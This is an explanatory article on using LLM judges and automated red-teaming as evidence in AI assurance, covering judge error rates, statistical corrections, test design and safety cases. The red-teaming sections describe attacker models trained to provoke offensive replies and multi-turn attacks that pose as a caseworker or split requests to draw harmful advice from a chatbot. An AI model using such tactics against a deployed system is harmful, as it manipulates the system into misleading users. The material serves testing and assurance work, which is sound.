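# LLM judges and automated red-teaming in AI assurance: reliability, regulation and policy

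## How one model grades or attacks another, and what assurance is

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, instructed to grade another AI system's output. Automated red-teaming uses software, usually another language model, to search for inputs that make an AI system fail. The system under test is the target, which may be a bare model or a whole application such as a customer-service chatbot. Developers, testing firms and governments now offer results from both methods as evidence that a target is safe or complies with a rule. Assurance is the work of gathering such evidence and communicating it so that other people can rely on it. How far they can rely on an automated result depends on what it establishes, for whom, and under what conditions.

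### The grading problem

A conventional software test compares an output with the expected one. This works for multiple-choice questions but not for free text, where one question has many acceptable answers. Suppose a public agency wants a chatbot to advise people about welfare benefits, and a woman asks whether she keeps her housing support if her adult son moves back in. A good reply could start with the rule or with a question about the son's income, and it could run to two sentences or a page. Exact matching would reject nearly all the good replies, and a keyword search would accept a wrong one that mentioned the right regulation.

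Researchers have long scored generated text with measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases it shares with a reference text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that such measures fail for chat assistants. In their opening example, two models correctly answered a multiple-choice question about the US Federal Reserve buying bonds, so a test that stopped there would have scored them equally. But when asked to give three examples of how this affects daily life, one model repeated "increasing the money supply" with small variations, while the other wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment.

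People can tell such replies apart, but slowly. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US research organisation RAND, administrative assistants took about five hours to grade 47 school essays. At that pace, grading two thousand chatbot replies would take more than 200 hours, and every change to the chatbot would mean grading again. The best LLM graders in the same study used less than a thousandth as much time and money.

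### How an LLM judge works

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models*, define a judge as one model combined with one judge prompt. Swap the model or reword the prompt and the result is a different judge, with error rates of its own. Grading a reply takes five steps:

1. The tester writes a rubric: the criteria and score levels that a grader, human or machine, applies. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in its *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from a group of ten governments and the like, expects domain experts to help write it and every score level to have explicit criteria.
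2. Software puts the rubric into a prompt, together with the user's question and the target's reply.
3. The tester may add a reference answer, which an expert has already accepted as correct.
4. The judge model generates a verdict in a fixed format, usually with a rationale of a few sentences.
5. Ordinary code extracts the verdict and adds it to a tally.

Even the routine steps of using a model as a judge can fail. Biskupski and Kleber started with 37 models and dropped seven because they did not reliably return a verdict that code could read. They lost three more, all from OpenAI, when content filters blocked the harmful text they were supposed to grade.

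The reference answer matters most where the judge model's own knowledge is weak. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, ten maths problems, each with two candidate answers shown in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. Some judges write their own reference before grading, including the Arena-Hard judge, which is covered in *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for judges. That would be risky in the benefits case, because if the housing rules changed after the judge model's training, its reference could repeat the old rule.

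A rationale makes a verdict easier to check, but it is also generated text and can be wrong. In the Federal Reserve example, GPT-4 sensibly preferred the fuller reply but mistakenly called it accurate. The reply said that bond purchases may push mortgage rates up, when they usually push them down.

Judges come in several forms, which testers can combine.

| Form | What the judge receives | What it returns | A use in the benefits case |
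|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | One reply and a scale | A score level | How clearly does the reply explain a payment? |
| Pairwise choice | Two replies to one question | The better reply, or a tie | Is the new version better than the old one? |
| Pass/fail | One reply and one criterion | Met or not met | Does the reply tell the claimant to report a change in income? |
| Fine-tuned classifier | One reply, often with its question | A fixed label | Is the reply abusive? |
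| Panel | The same reply, sent to several judges | A combined verdict | Is a borderline eligibility answer acceptable? |

Pairwise choice is a weak basis for assurance because it ranks two replies without showing that either is good enough. If both replies give unlawful advice, one can still win. The number of comparisons also grows quickly. Comparing every pair among *n* systems takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons per question, or 190 for 20 systems. Because the order of the replies can affect the verdict, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same reply won both times.

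A single score avoids the pairing problem, but someone has to choose the passing level. Pass/fail questions suit rubrics with many separate requirements. In one method Dev and colleagues tested, the judge checks one required item per call, and code adds up the results.

A fine-tuned classifier is a model with extra training for one grading task. Llama Guard 3, for example, returns "safe" or "unsafe". IMDA, Singapore's infocommunications and media regulator, says in its voluntary *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) that such classifiers give more consistent verdicts, but warns that they may not carry over to other tests. Testers can also use a panel of judges, which can vote, average their scores or debate. Panels help less when their members share a blind spot, as models with similar training data may. A cheaper option is a second-level judge,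 a further model call that reviews and corrects the first verdict. *Autorubric* (2026), an open-source grading framework, supports panels and also lets a judge abstain, which is a natural point for the tester to bring in a person.

Terminology varies. The International Network treats "LLM-as-a-judge" and "autograder" as synonyms, while Dev and colleagues use "autograder" only for judges that score one reply on a scale. The term "LLM judge" covers both.

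Many checks don't need an LLM judge. If every reply about appeals must include a link to the appeals form, a line of code can check for it cheaply and give the same result every time. IMDA recommends rules of this kind for objective criteria. Such rules fail on paraphrase and implication, where a judge is more useful, but a judge may give different verdicts on the same text on different runs. It may also share the weakness being tested, such as a poor grasp of veiled insults. IMDA therefore wants human experts to check a sample of the verdicts, especially when the stakes are high. Human graders also make mistakes and disagree with each other, so their verdicts, the usual standard for evaluating a judge, are slightly unreliable too.

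The idea of using models as graders was already circulating when Zheng and colleagues published the first systematic study of it in 2023. They built MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from roleplay to mathematics, and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put the same question to two anonymous models and voted for the better reply. GPT-4's choices matched human choices more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. This result did much to make the method respectable, but it measured agreement about which reply people preferred, and a benefits claimant may well prefer a wrong answer if it sounds more confident than the correct one.

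### How automated red-teaming works

A judge grades only the replies it receives, and those depend on which questions somebody thought to ask. Red-teaming, a term from security, means probing a system for weaknesses its makers did not foresee. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into posting racist messages. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) cited this as the kind of oversight that handwritten tests miss, and proposed having a second model write the tests.

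In their procedure, an attacker model wrote a test question *x*, and the target, a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, wrote a reply *y*. A classifier then assigned *r*(*x*, *y*), the probability that the reply was offensive. The attacker model's first prompt was simply "List of questions to ask someone", followed by the number one. It generated half a million questions, and the classifier flagged 18,444 of the replies, or 3.7%.

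Perez and colleagues next used successful questions as examples for the attacker model, then as training data, and finally trained the model by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that here rewarded questions with a high *r*(*x*, *y*). A penalty discouraged it from straying far from ordinary text. At the weakest penalty, more than 40% of questions drew a flagged reply, but 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?", so they mostly exploited a single weakness. The target chatbot was the same throughout, so the rise from 3.7% to more than 40% came entirely from more effective questions.

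Newer tools hold a conversation with the chatbot they are testing. The tester sets a goal, such as getting the benefits chatbot to advise a claimant to hide income. The attacker model writes an opening message, the chatbot replies, and a judge scores the reply against the goal. If the score is too low, the attacker model changes its approach, for example by posing as a caseworker or splitting the request into innocent-looking pieces. The loop ends when the judge records that the chatbot has failed or the budget runs out.

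The attack therefore includes a judge, and the judge's errors do more damage here than in plain grading. Suppose the chatbot describes how investigators detect hidden income, and the judge mistakes this for advice on hiding it. The tester gets a false alarm, and an attacker model that learns from its successes produces more of the same. If the judge instead passes a reply that hints at a real evasion, the attacker model may drop an approach that was about to work, and the final count won't include the failure. Perez and colleagues advised having people confirm the flagged cases when false alarms are common, though reviewing only those cases won't catch misses. They warned that misses are worse than false alarms because whole types of failure can escape notice.

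The usual summary figure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test goals, for which the target's response is scored as a failure. This rate means little unless the test inputs fit the application. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security of AI Applications* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) gives the example of a banking chatbot, for which the rate can mislead if the probes have nothing to do with banking. Similarly, testing whether a benefits chatbot refuses to explain bomb-making does not show how it handles a forged tenancy agreement.

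### From a test result to assurance

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process, product or organisation. For AI, that something is trustworthiness. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government advisory body, described two problems to solve, which were finding out whether a system deserves trust and telling people the answer at a level they can use. *Public attitudes towards AI assurance*, research by Thinks Strategy and Insight for the UK government, found that organisations still mean different things by the same terms.

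In practice, assurance is a chain from requirement to claim, test, evidence and decision. The agency's requirement for the benefits chatbot is that its advice must agree with the current rules. That is too broad to test, so the contractor who built the chatbot narrows it to the claim that, on the questions claimants commonly ask, the chatbot either states eligibility correctly or sends the person to a caseworker. This claim leaves out people with uncommon circumstances, who are often the ones who most need advice.

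For the test, caseworkers write questions, reference answers and a rubric, an LLM judge grades the replies, and an attacker model tries to extract bad advice. The issue is construct validity, which is whether the test measures what its users think it measures. If the rubric gives most of its credit for clarity and courtesy, the test mostly measures those qualities rather than the quality of the advice. The International Network warns that automation encourages testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily, and asks them to treat the choice to automate as a separate design decision.

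The evidence includes the overall score, the chatbot's replies, the judge's verdicts and rationales, the version of each model, the prompts and the settings. It should also include a validation sample of outputs that people have labelled, which the tester uses to measure the judge's errors. The agency uses this evidence to decide whether to launch the chatbot, postpone it, or limit it to general information and leave individual eligibility to staff. IMDA advises setting the passing threshold before testing and lets each organisation choose the level, since a medical tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry desk. Common standards also matter, because without them "we have advice, not assurance", according to the UK government.

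Who runs the test also affects what it can show. The developer of the underlying model can look inside it and test it early, but has never seen the agency's instructions, document search or filters. The model may work well while the document search fetches last year's payment rates. The deployer, here the agency, knows its claimants and can test the whole application, but it may have promised a launch date, which gives it a reason to want a pass. A third-party assessor, an organisation that is neither developer nor deployer, has less to gain from a pass. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology values such assessors for independent verification, but its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that they often struggle to get the information they need, partly because clients fear exposing trade secrets. Even an outside assessor's judge may make the same mistakes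 as the chatbot if both run on the same model.

People then use the result for different purposes. The agency, as buyer, needs to decide whether to accept the contractor's work. A regulator wants to know whether the chatbot meets a particular rule, perhaps including a legal duty to test. An insurer needs to estimate how often the chatbot will give bad advice and what that will cost. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), submitted to the US standards agency, The Box Commons observed that evaluation results are increasingly used in insurance underwriting as well as compliance and credentials, and so reach readers with no technical training. The woman with the housing question will probably never see the test report, so she relies on the agency to have understood it.

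## What an imperfect judge's score can establish

Suppose an LLM judge grades 2,000 of the benefits chatbot's replies and flags 160 of them, or 8%, as bad advice. The chatbot's true failure rate may differ from 8% because the judge, like a medical screening test, misses some bad replies and flags some acceptable ones. Its sensitivity is the share of truly bad replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of truly acceptable replies that it passes. A tester measures both on the validation sample and uses them to estimate the true failure rate from the 8%, though the estimate is often imprecise.

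### Why raw agreement misleads

A simpler measure of a judge is the share of outputs on which it agrees with people, like the 80% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4. When failures are rare, this figure is close to useless, because it can rank a judge that catches no failures above one that catches most of them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs are unsafe. A judge that always answers "safe" agrees with people on the other 950, or 95% of the time. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 catches 40 of the 50 unsafe outputs but also raises about 48 false alarms, so it agrees with people only 94% of the time.

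Cohen's kappa discounts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if both graders assigned labels at random but kept their usual rates of "safe" and "unsafe". Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. People label 95% of outputs "safe" and the first judge labels all of them "safe", so *p*ₑ = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, and kappa is zero. The second judge flags 8.75% of outputs, which makes *p*ₑ about 0.87 and kappa 0.55.

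Kappa also has a weakness, because it changes with the failure rate. If half the outputs were unsafe, the second judge would have a kappa of 0.75 with the same error rates. A tester who validates a judge on a balanced sample can therefore report a kappa that won't hold in use. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) instead summarises judge quality with Youden's *J*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It equals 0.75 for this judge whether failures are common or rare, and it is zero for a judge that flags good and bad outputs at the same rate.

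### Correcting the flagged rate

Flags come from two places: bad outputs that the judge catches, and good outputs that it flags by mistake. If *θ* is the true failure rate, the flagged rate *p* is therefore

*p* = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

Solving for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula for medical screening in 1978, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. For the benefits chatbot, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%, half the raw figure. At that rate, 80 of 2,000 replies are bad, and the judge catches 64 of them. It also flags 5% of the 1,920 good replies, or 96, so most of its 160 flags are false alarms.

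The estimate depends heavily on the specificity. If specificity is 0.93, the same 8% implies a true rate of 1.4%, and if it is 0.97, a true rate of 6.5%. Estimating specificity to within two percentage points either way takes about 450 replies that humans have labelled acceptable. With 100, the margin is about four points. Sensitivity matters much less in this example because so few replies are bad. Moving it from 0.70 to 0.90 shifts the estimate from 4.6% to 3.5%. Lee and colleagues conclude that a tester should devote more of the labelling budget to the kind of output that dominates the test. Their procedure starts with a pilot of about ten labels of each kind, then calculates how to divide the rest.

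They also give a confidence interval for the corrected rate. Its variance is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / *J*²

where *Se* and *Sp* are sensitivity and specificity, *n* is the number of outputs that only the judge grades, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of good and bad outputs in the validation sample. More judge verdicts shrink only the first term. Dividing by *J*² makes a weak judge very expensive, since at a *J* of 0.2 the interval is five times as wide as the bracket alone would imply. In Lee and colleagues' simulations, with 10,000 runs at each setting, 95% intervals built on the raw score hardly ever contained the true value, while the corrected ones contained it about 95% of the time.

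The formula can also give impossible results. If the judge had flagged only 4% of the chatbot's replies, less than its 5% false-alarm rate, the estimated failure rate would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI and human peer review, faced this problem when it used a model to decide whether items from two reviewers of the same paper were similar. The model had found 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others, so its false-alarm rate was 3.2%. When the flagged rate fell below that, the study set the estimate to zero. This is reasonable arithmetic, but a zero produced this way isn't evidence that failures are absent, because it means only that the judge is too inaccurate to detect the failure rate.

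Assurance usually needs a decision as well as an estimate. Suppose the agency will launch only if fewer than 5% of replies are bad. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert such a limit into a limit on the share of replies the judge flags. At a true rate of 5%, this judge would flag 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05, or 8.75%. Their test then lowers the limit to allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge, so that an unacceptable system passes at most 5% of the time. If people have labelled 1,000 randomly chosen replies, about 40 of them bad, the limit drops to about 7.2%. The judge flagged 8% of the chatbot's replies, so the chatbot doesn't pass, although the best estimate of its failure rate is below the agency's limit.

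### Starting from the human labels

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, proposed another way to combine a few human labels with many machine predictions. The tester takes the judge's average on the large unlabelled set and subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled set:

estimate = judge's rate on unlabelled outputs − (judge's rate − people's rate on labelled outputs)

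Suppose people label 1,000 replies and find 45 bad ones, while the judge flags 85 of the same replies. The judge over-counts by four percentage points, so if it flags 8% of the other 2,000 replies, the corrected estimate for those is 4%. The method doesn't assume the judge is accurate, and the confidence interval is still valid with a bad judge, though wider.

Prediction-powered inference requires the labelled and unlabelled outputs to come from the same population. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the judge must also be independent of the labels, because a model fitted to the same data will look too accurate and give intervals that are too narrow. A tester who rewords the judge prompt until it matches the validation sample breaks this condition and needs a fresh sample. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) warns against using judge verdicts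 in place of human labels to plan the size of a study, because this leads to samples that are too small.

The original method can do worse than using the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this with a weight, *λ*, that sets how much the judge's verdicts count. If the verdicts carry little information, *λ* moves towards zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. The published formulas give the following approximate margins for the benefits example, assuming a true failure rate of 4%, human labels on 1,000 random replies and judge verdicts on 2,000 more.

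| Method | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Count the bad replies among the 1,000 and ignore the judge | ±1.2 |
| Correction from sensitivity and specificity | ±2.5 |
| Original prediction-powered inference | ±1.9 |
| PPI++ | ±1.1 |

Once people have labelled 1,000 replies, this judge adds almost nothing, and two of the three ways of using it make the estimate worse. Even unlimited judge verdicts would only reduce the correction formula's margin of error to about ±1.9. The judge is fairly good, but failures are so rare that its false alarms outnumber them.

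Judges are more useful when they are more accurate or when failures are more common. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction formula beats using the same number of human labels directly. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85 even in the most favourable case, where half the outputs fail. They then tested seven judges against human votes on Chatbot Arena. None was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker models. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. Preferences between chat replies seem to be hard to predict. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same outcome as people in only 68% of comparisons. That study also trained a classifier to predict when people would agree with the judge.

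### When errors differ between targets

The advantage of the older correction formula is that its labels may be reusable. Prediction-powered inference needs new labels whenever the chatbot changes, because its correction depends on how often the chatbot fails. The older formula uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Lee and colleagues showed that if these two stay constant, the formula remains unbiased when the failure rate differs between the validation sample and the test, while prediction-powered inference does not. If they stay constant across chatbots, a testing firm could validate its judge once and use it on every client's system.

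But the judge may be more accurate on some systems than on others. Suppose chatbot A gives bad advice 4% of the time and chatbot B 8%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 for both. Its specificity is 0.95 on B but only 0.90 on A, perhaps because A's cautious phrasing resembles evasion. The judge then flags 12.8% of A's replies and 11.0% of B's, so B scores better even though it gives bad advice twice as often. If both gave bad advice 4% of the time, the judge would still flag 12.8% of A's replies but only 8% of B's. Experiments have found many such biases, including one towards longer answers.

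Fiedler found both effects in real data. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with an answer key, so the true difference in accuracy was known. Two larger models acted as judges. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw verdicts | Correction with shared error rates | PPI++ |
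|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | +13.7 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but the raw verdicts and the shared correction, which used one set of error rates for both models, ranked it below Qwen, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. The judges were far less accurate on Gemma 3's answers. Mistral Large, for example, had a *J* of 0.09 on them, close to guessing, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. In maths, the models were almost tied, but both methods gave Qwen a clear lead. The shared correction made the estimates worse in all four comparisons.

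PPI++, with separate labels for each model, got the direction right in biology but exaggerated the gap, and in maths it correctly found no clear difference. Even with separate labels, the older formula failed in biology, where one interval ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points. Fiedler advises testers to report sensitivity, specificity and *J* for each target, with intervals, and to check whether *J* differs between targets before sharing labels. Passing that check doesn't guarantee that sharing labels will work, because in maths the shared correction failed even though the intervals for the difference in *J* included zero. If *J* is low, testers should claim less rather than try different estimators until one gives a convenient answer. These results cover only two subjects and two small models, so they don't show how often comparisons go wrong, but they do show that testers can't assume a judge's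 errors cancel.

### Modelling graders and questions

Sensitivity and specificity suit pass/fail verdicts. For score levels, and for working out why graders disagree, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute built a regression framework. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, model each score as the sum of separate influences. In a simple version, a person and a judge both grade replies from targets A and B on a scale from 1 to 10, and each reply has a position *φ* on a hidden continuous scale:

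*φ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × grader + *β*₂ × target

The grader term is +1 for the judge and −1 for the person, and the target term is +1 for A and −1 for B. The model also estimates cutpoints that divide the hidden scale into the ten score levels, so a step from 5 to 6 can differ in size from a step from 9 to 10. After fitting, 2*β*₁ is the gap between judge and person, and 2*β*₂ is the gap between the two targets after allowing for who graded them. The framework is Bayesian, so it returns a range of plausible values for each coefficient, with their probabilities.

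Adding a term to the statistical model for each pairing of grader and target shows whether a judge favours models from its own family, and adding one for answer length shows whether it rewards long answers. With several human graders and several LLM judges, the statistical model can also estimate how strict each one is and how the two groups differ on average.

Kappa and similar statistics can't distinguish a consistent difference in strictness from random inconsistency. In one of Dubois and colleagues' examples, Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure for any number of graders, came out below zero, which would normally be grounds for rejecting the judge. The regression showed that the judge was consistently harsher, and agreement rose substantially once they removed that offset. A tester can correct for consistent harshness but can do little with random scores. All the examples use simulated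 data, so they show what the method can detect, not how real judges behave. The UK AI Security Institute, in *LLM judges on trial*, says evaluators need to check an autograder on the specific task, and the framework lets them do so during the evaluation.

The choice of test questions also adds uncertainty. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider class of questions that the set represents. If caseworkers write 200 test questions, benchmark accuracy covers only those 200. The agency's claim is about the questions claimants commonly ask, so it needs generalised accuracy, which is less certain because another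 200 questions would have given a somewhat different result.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with generalised linear mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as a random draw from a larger population and estimate it alongside each AI model's ability. They applied this method to results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of AI models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on the wider class of questions. The mixed models usually gave narrower intervals than simple averaging, but they require more assumptions about the data.

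They also show where models are inconsistent. A set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. Success on the tables varied more from question to question, while on the arguments the models were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next. If a benefits chatbot reliably fails on questions about adult children, staff can fix the problem or route those questions to a caseworker, but they can't isolate the problem this way if the chatbot answers everything erratically. The three benchmarks have fixed answers, so their results don't include the errors an LLM judge would add.

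### When the judge flags nothing

A system can show no failures in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If each case fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. By the resulting "rule of three", a tester who sees no failures in *n* random cases can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*. For 300 cases, that bound is 1%. If the judge's sensitivity is only 0.80, the bound on the true failure rate rises to 1.25%, because the judge misses some failures.

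*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a paper from the security firm APIsec, applies this reasoning to public safety benchmarks. If a model passes all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, the result can show with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174. The benchmark is therefore useful for detecting common failures but weak for rare ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still pass all 520 59% of the time. Cutting that chance to 5% would take nearly 3,000 requests, or about 300,000 for a model that fails once in 100,000.

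The rule assumes independent cases, but benchmark writers often produce many variants of a few templates. Statisticians approximate the lost information by dividing the number of cases by a design effect of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of variants per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones.

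It also requires test cases drawn as they would be in real use, and more testing can't make up for cases that aren't. A chatbot that handles every textbook question about housing support may fail most people who write in a second language. If the test contains no such messages, no number of passed tests can put an upper limit on that failure rate. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user messages. By one measure of shared wording, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and only 0.057 to the real messages. The real messages mostly show ordinary use, though, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

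Automated red-teaming makes both conditions harder to meet, because the attacker model chooses each input based on earlier replies. Kaur argues that a campaign of 100 such messages is one trial, and that a second trial requires a fresh start with no shared memory. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most prediction-powered methods also assume that the choice of cases doesn't depend on earlier results. Newer versions relax this assumption.

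The strength of the evidence from a failed attack depends on how often the same attack fails against systems known to be unsafe and against systems known to be acceptable. Suppose a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. It is then nine times as likely to fail against a chatbot that is acceptable as against one that is unsafe (90% against 10%), so a single failed campaign is strong evidence that the chatbot is acceptable. If the campaign instead breaks 85% of acceptable systems, the ratio drops to 1.5 (15% against 10%). Testers have to run the attack on reference systems to estimate these rates, and Kaur found that almost no laboratory publishes the results.

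### Wrong rubrics and conflicting labels

All these methods treat the human labels as the truth, so they can't detect a faulty rubric. Suppose the benefits rubric covers whether a reply states the correct payment rate, but not whether it tells the claimant to report a change in income. A reply that gives the correct rate but omits that instruction passes with both graders. Sensitivity and specificity could both be 1.0, and the interval as narrow as the budget allows, even if claimants run up debts they don't know about because they weren't told to report the change.

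Errors in the labels do similar damage. Suppose 1% of replies are truly bad, and human labellers catch all of them but also mark 2% of the good replies as bad. They will report a failure rate of about 3%, and every method above will converge on that figure as the sample grows. The errors also make the judge look worse than it is. Out of 10,000 replies, the labellers would mark 298 as bad, including the 100 that truly are. A flawless judge would flag only those 100, so its measured sensitivity would be about 34%.

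Two experienced caseworkers may disagree over whether "you should be fine, but check with us" is acceptable advice without either making a mistake, because the rubric doesn't settle it or the agency has never decided. Lee and colleagues assume that such disagreement is absent or that a protocol has resolved it before the statistical analysis. A regression can show that one caseworker is stricter than another, but not which of them is right. Whoever is responsible for the rule must decide that, and then the rubric needs to be clarified and new labels collected. Until then, a tester can grade against each interpretation of the rubric separately and report both failure rates.

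### Judges in safety cases

In safety-critical industries, a developer may have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) asked what a judge's verdict could contribute to a safety case. They work at the University of York and Bradford Royal Infirmary, and they built a demonstration around anaesthesia. One model plays an anaesthetist and writes a risk assessment from a patient's record. Others play specialists, such as a cardiologist, and write their own. A judge then compares the anaesthetist's assessment with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100.

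Bleomycin, a chemotherapy drug, can leave a patient's lungs sensitive to high oxygen levels for years, so routine oxygen during an operation may cause fatal damage. The warning can be one old entry in a long medical record. Could an assessment miss that entry and still get a high score?

The score combines coverage of the specialist's risks (30%), critical items (30%), correctness and specificity (20%), ordering of risks (10%) and recommended actions (10%). Missing one critical item limits the critical-items score to 0.40, but if everything else were perfect, the total would still be 82, in the "medium" band. A second rule therefore caps the total at 69 after a major miss and sends the case to a person. Without the cap, high marks on the other parts would hide a dangerous omission, which is why a safety case has to justify its weights.

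Other parts of the score were harder to defend. The judge's instructions told it to "penalise" inaccuracies without saying by how much, and to check whether statements were "factually supported" without defining the phrase. The judge described coverage as matched items divided by total items, but its prompt didn't include this calculation, and nothing showed that the model had performed it. Even with correct arithmetic, the result would depend on the model recognising that "SpO₂" and "arterial oxygen saturation" mean the same thing. Clegg and colleagues conclude that a judge's explanation of its score isn't sufficient evidence for a safety claim. They want an explicit definition of each measure, a link from each finding to the source text, and arithmetic in ordinary code that an assessor can trace. Low agreement between evaluators should trigger human review.

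Their paper reports no error rates, so it can't show how often such a judge fails, but it does support an argument about what evidence a safety case needs. The argument is strongest for omissions. If the anaesthetist model and the specialist model both overlook bleomycin, their assessments agree, the score stays high and no review follows. Sorting text into fixed categories avoids this risk, and most reported successes for judges in safety-critical settings involve tasks of that kind. For a summary or a risk assessment, the only way Clegg and colleagues know to check for omissions is to compare the output with the source by hand.

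## Experiments on how well models grade other models

LLM judges did well in a broad recent test of sorting text into fixed categories. Biskupski and Kleber collected 534 items in eight sets, most of them a prompt with a model's answer, and one person supplied the correct verdict for each item. Six sets dealt with unwanted content, such as encouragement of violence, personal data or remarks that could damage a brand. For the other two, the judges had to decide whether an answer was true, given a reference, and whether two short statements meant the same thing. A first round on part of the data eliminated the weaker models and grading prompts, and then 12 models with three prompts each graded every item.

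The study scored judges by F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that are truly bad. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, reached 0.96 with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Several open models with at least 32 billion parameters also did well, as did the smaller Qwen2.5 14B. This is useful to testers who can't send claimants' data to an outside company. The researchers ran every judge five times, and agreement between runs never fell below 95.5%. They concluded that judges are a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks.

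That conclusion is fair for the conditions they tested, which were English text, one question with one answer, and a yes-or-no verdict. But about half the items were bad, which inflates F1. A judge with sensitivity and specificity of 0.96 has an F1 of 0.96 on such a set. If only 4% of items were bad, as in the benefits example, the same judge's F1 would be 0.66 and half its flags would be false alarms.

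Biskupski and Kleber also tried two supposed improvements. Adding a second-level judge, with the same model in both roles, made nearly every combination worse, GPT-4o only slightly and the small models by more. Fine-tuned classifiers did worse on average than a general model of similar size, and the two ShieldGemma classifiers did about as well as guessing. However, Granite 3 Guardian beat the general model in four of the six categories it was built for, so a classifier can still be a good choice when the tester's rule is close to the one it learned.

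### Order, length and family

To test whether an irrelevant feature affects a judge, an experimenter changes only that feature. To test the effect of order, for example, they swap the two candidates. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found that a swap moved a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points on *TASTE*, a benchmark in which models compare proposals for AI safety research. The usual remedy is to average the two orders, which cancels a bias towards the first or second position but can't make up for a model's failure to judge quality. Baig, Joren and Benton did this, and the models with the largest swings still tended to have the lowest scores.

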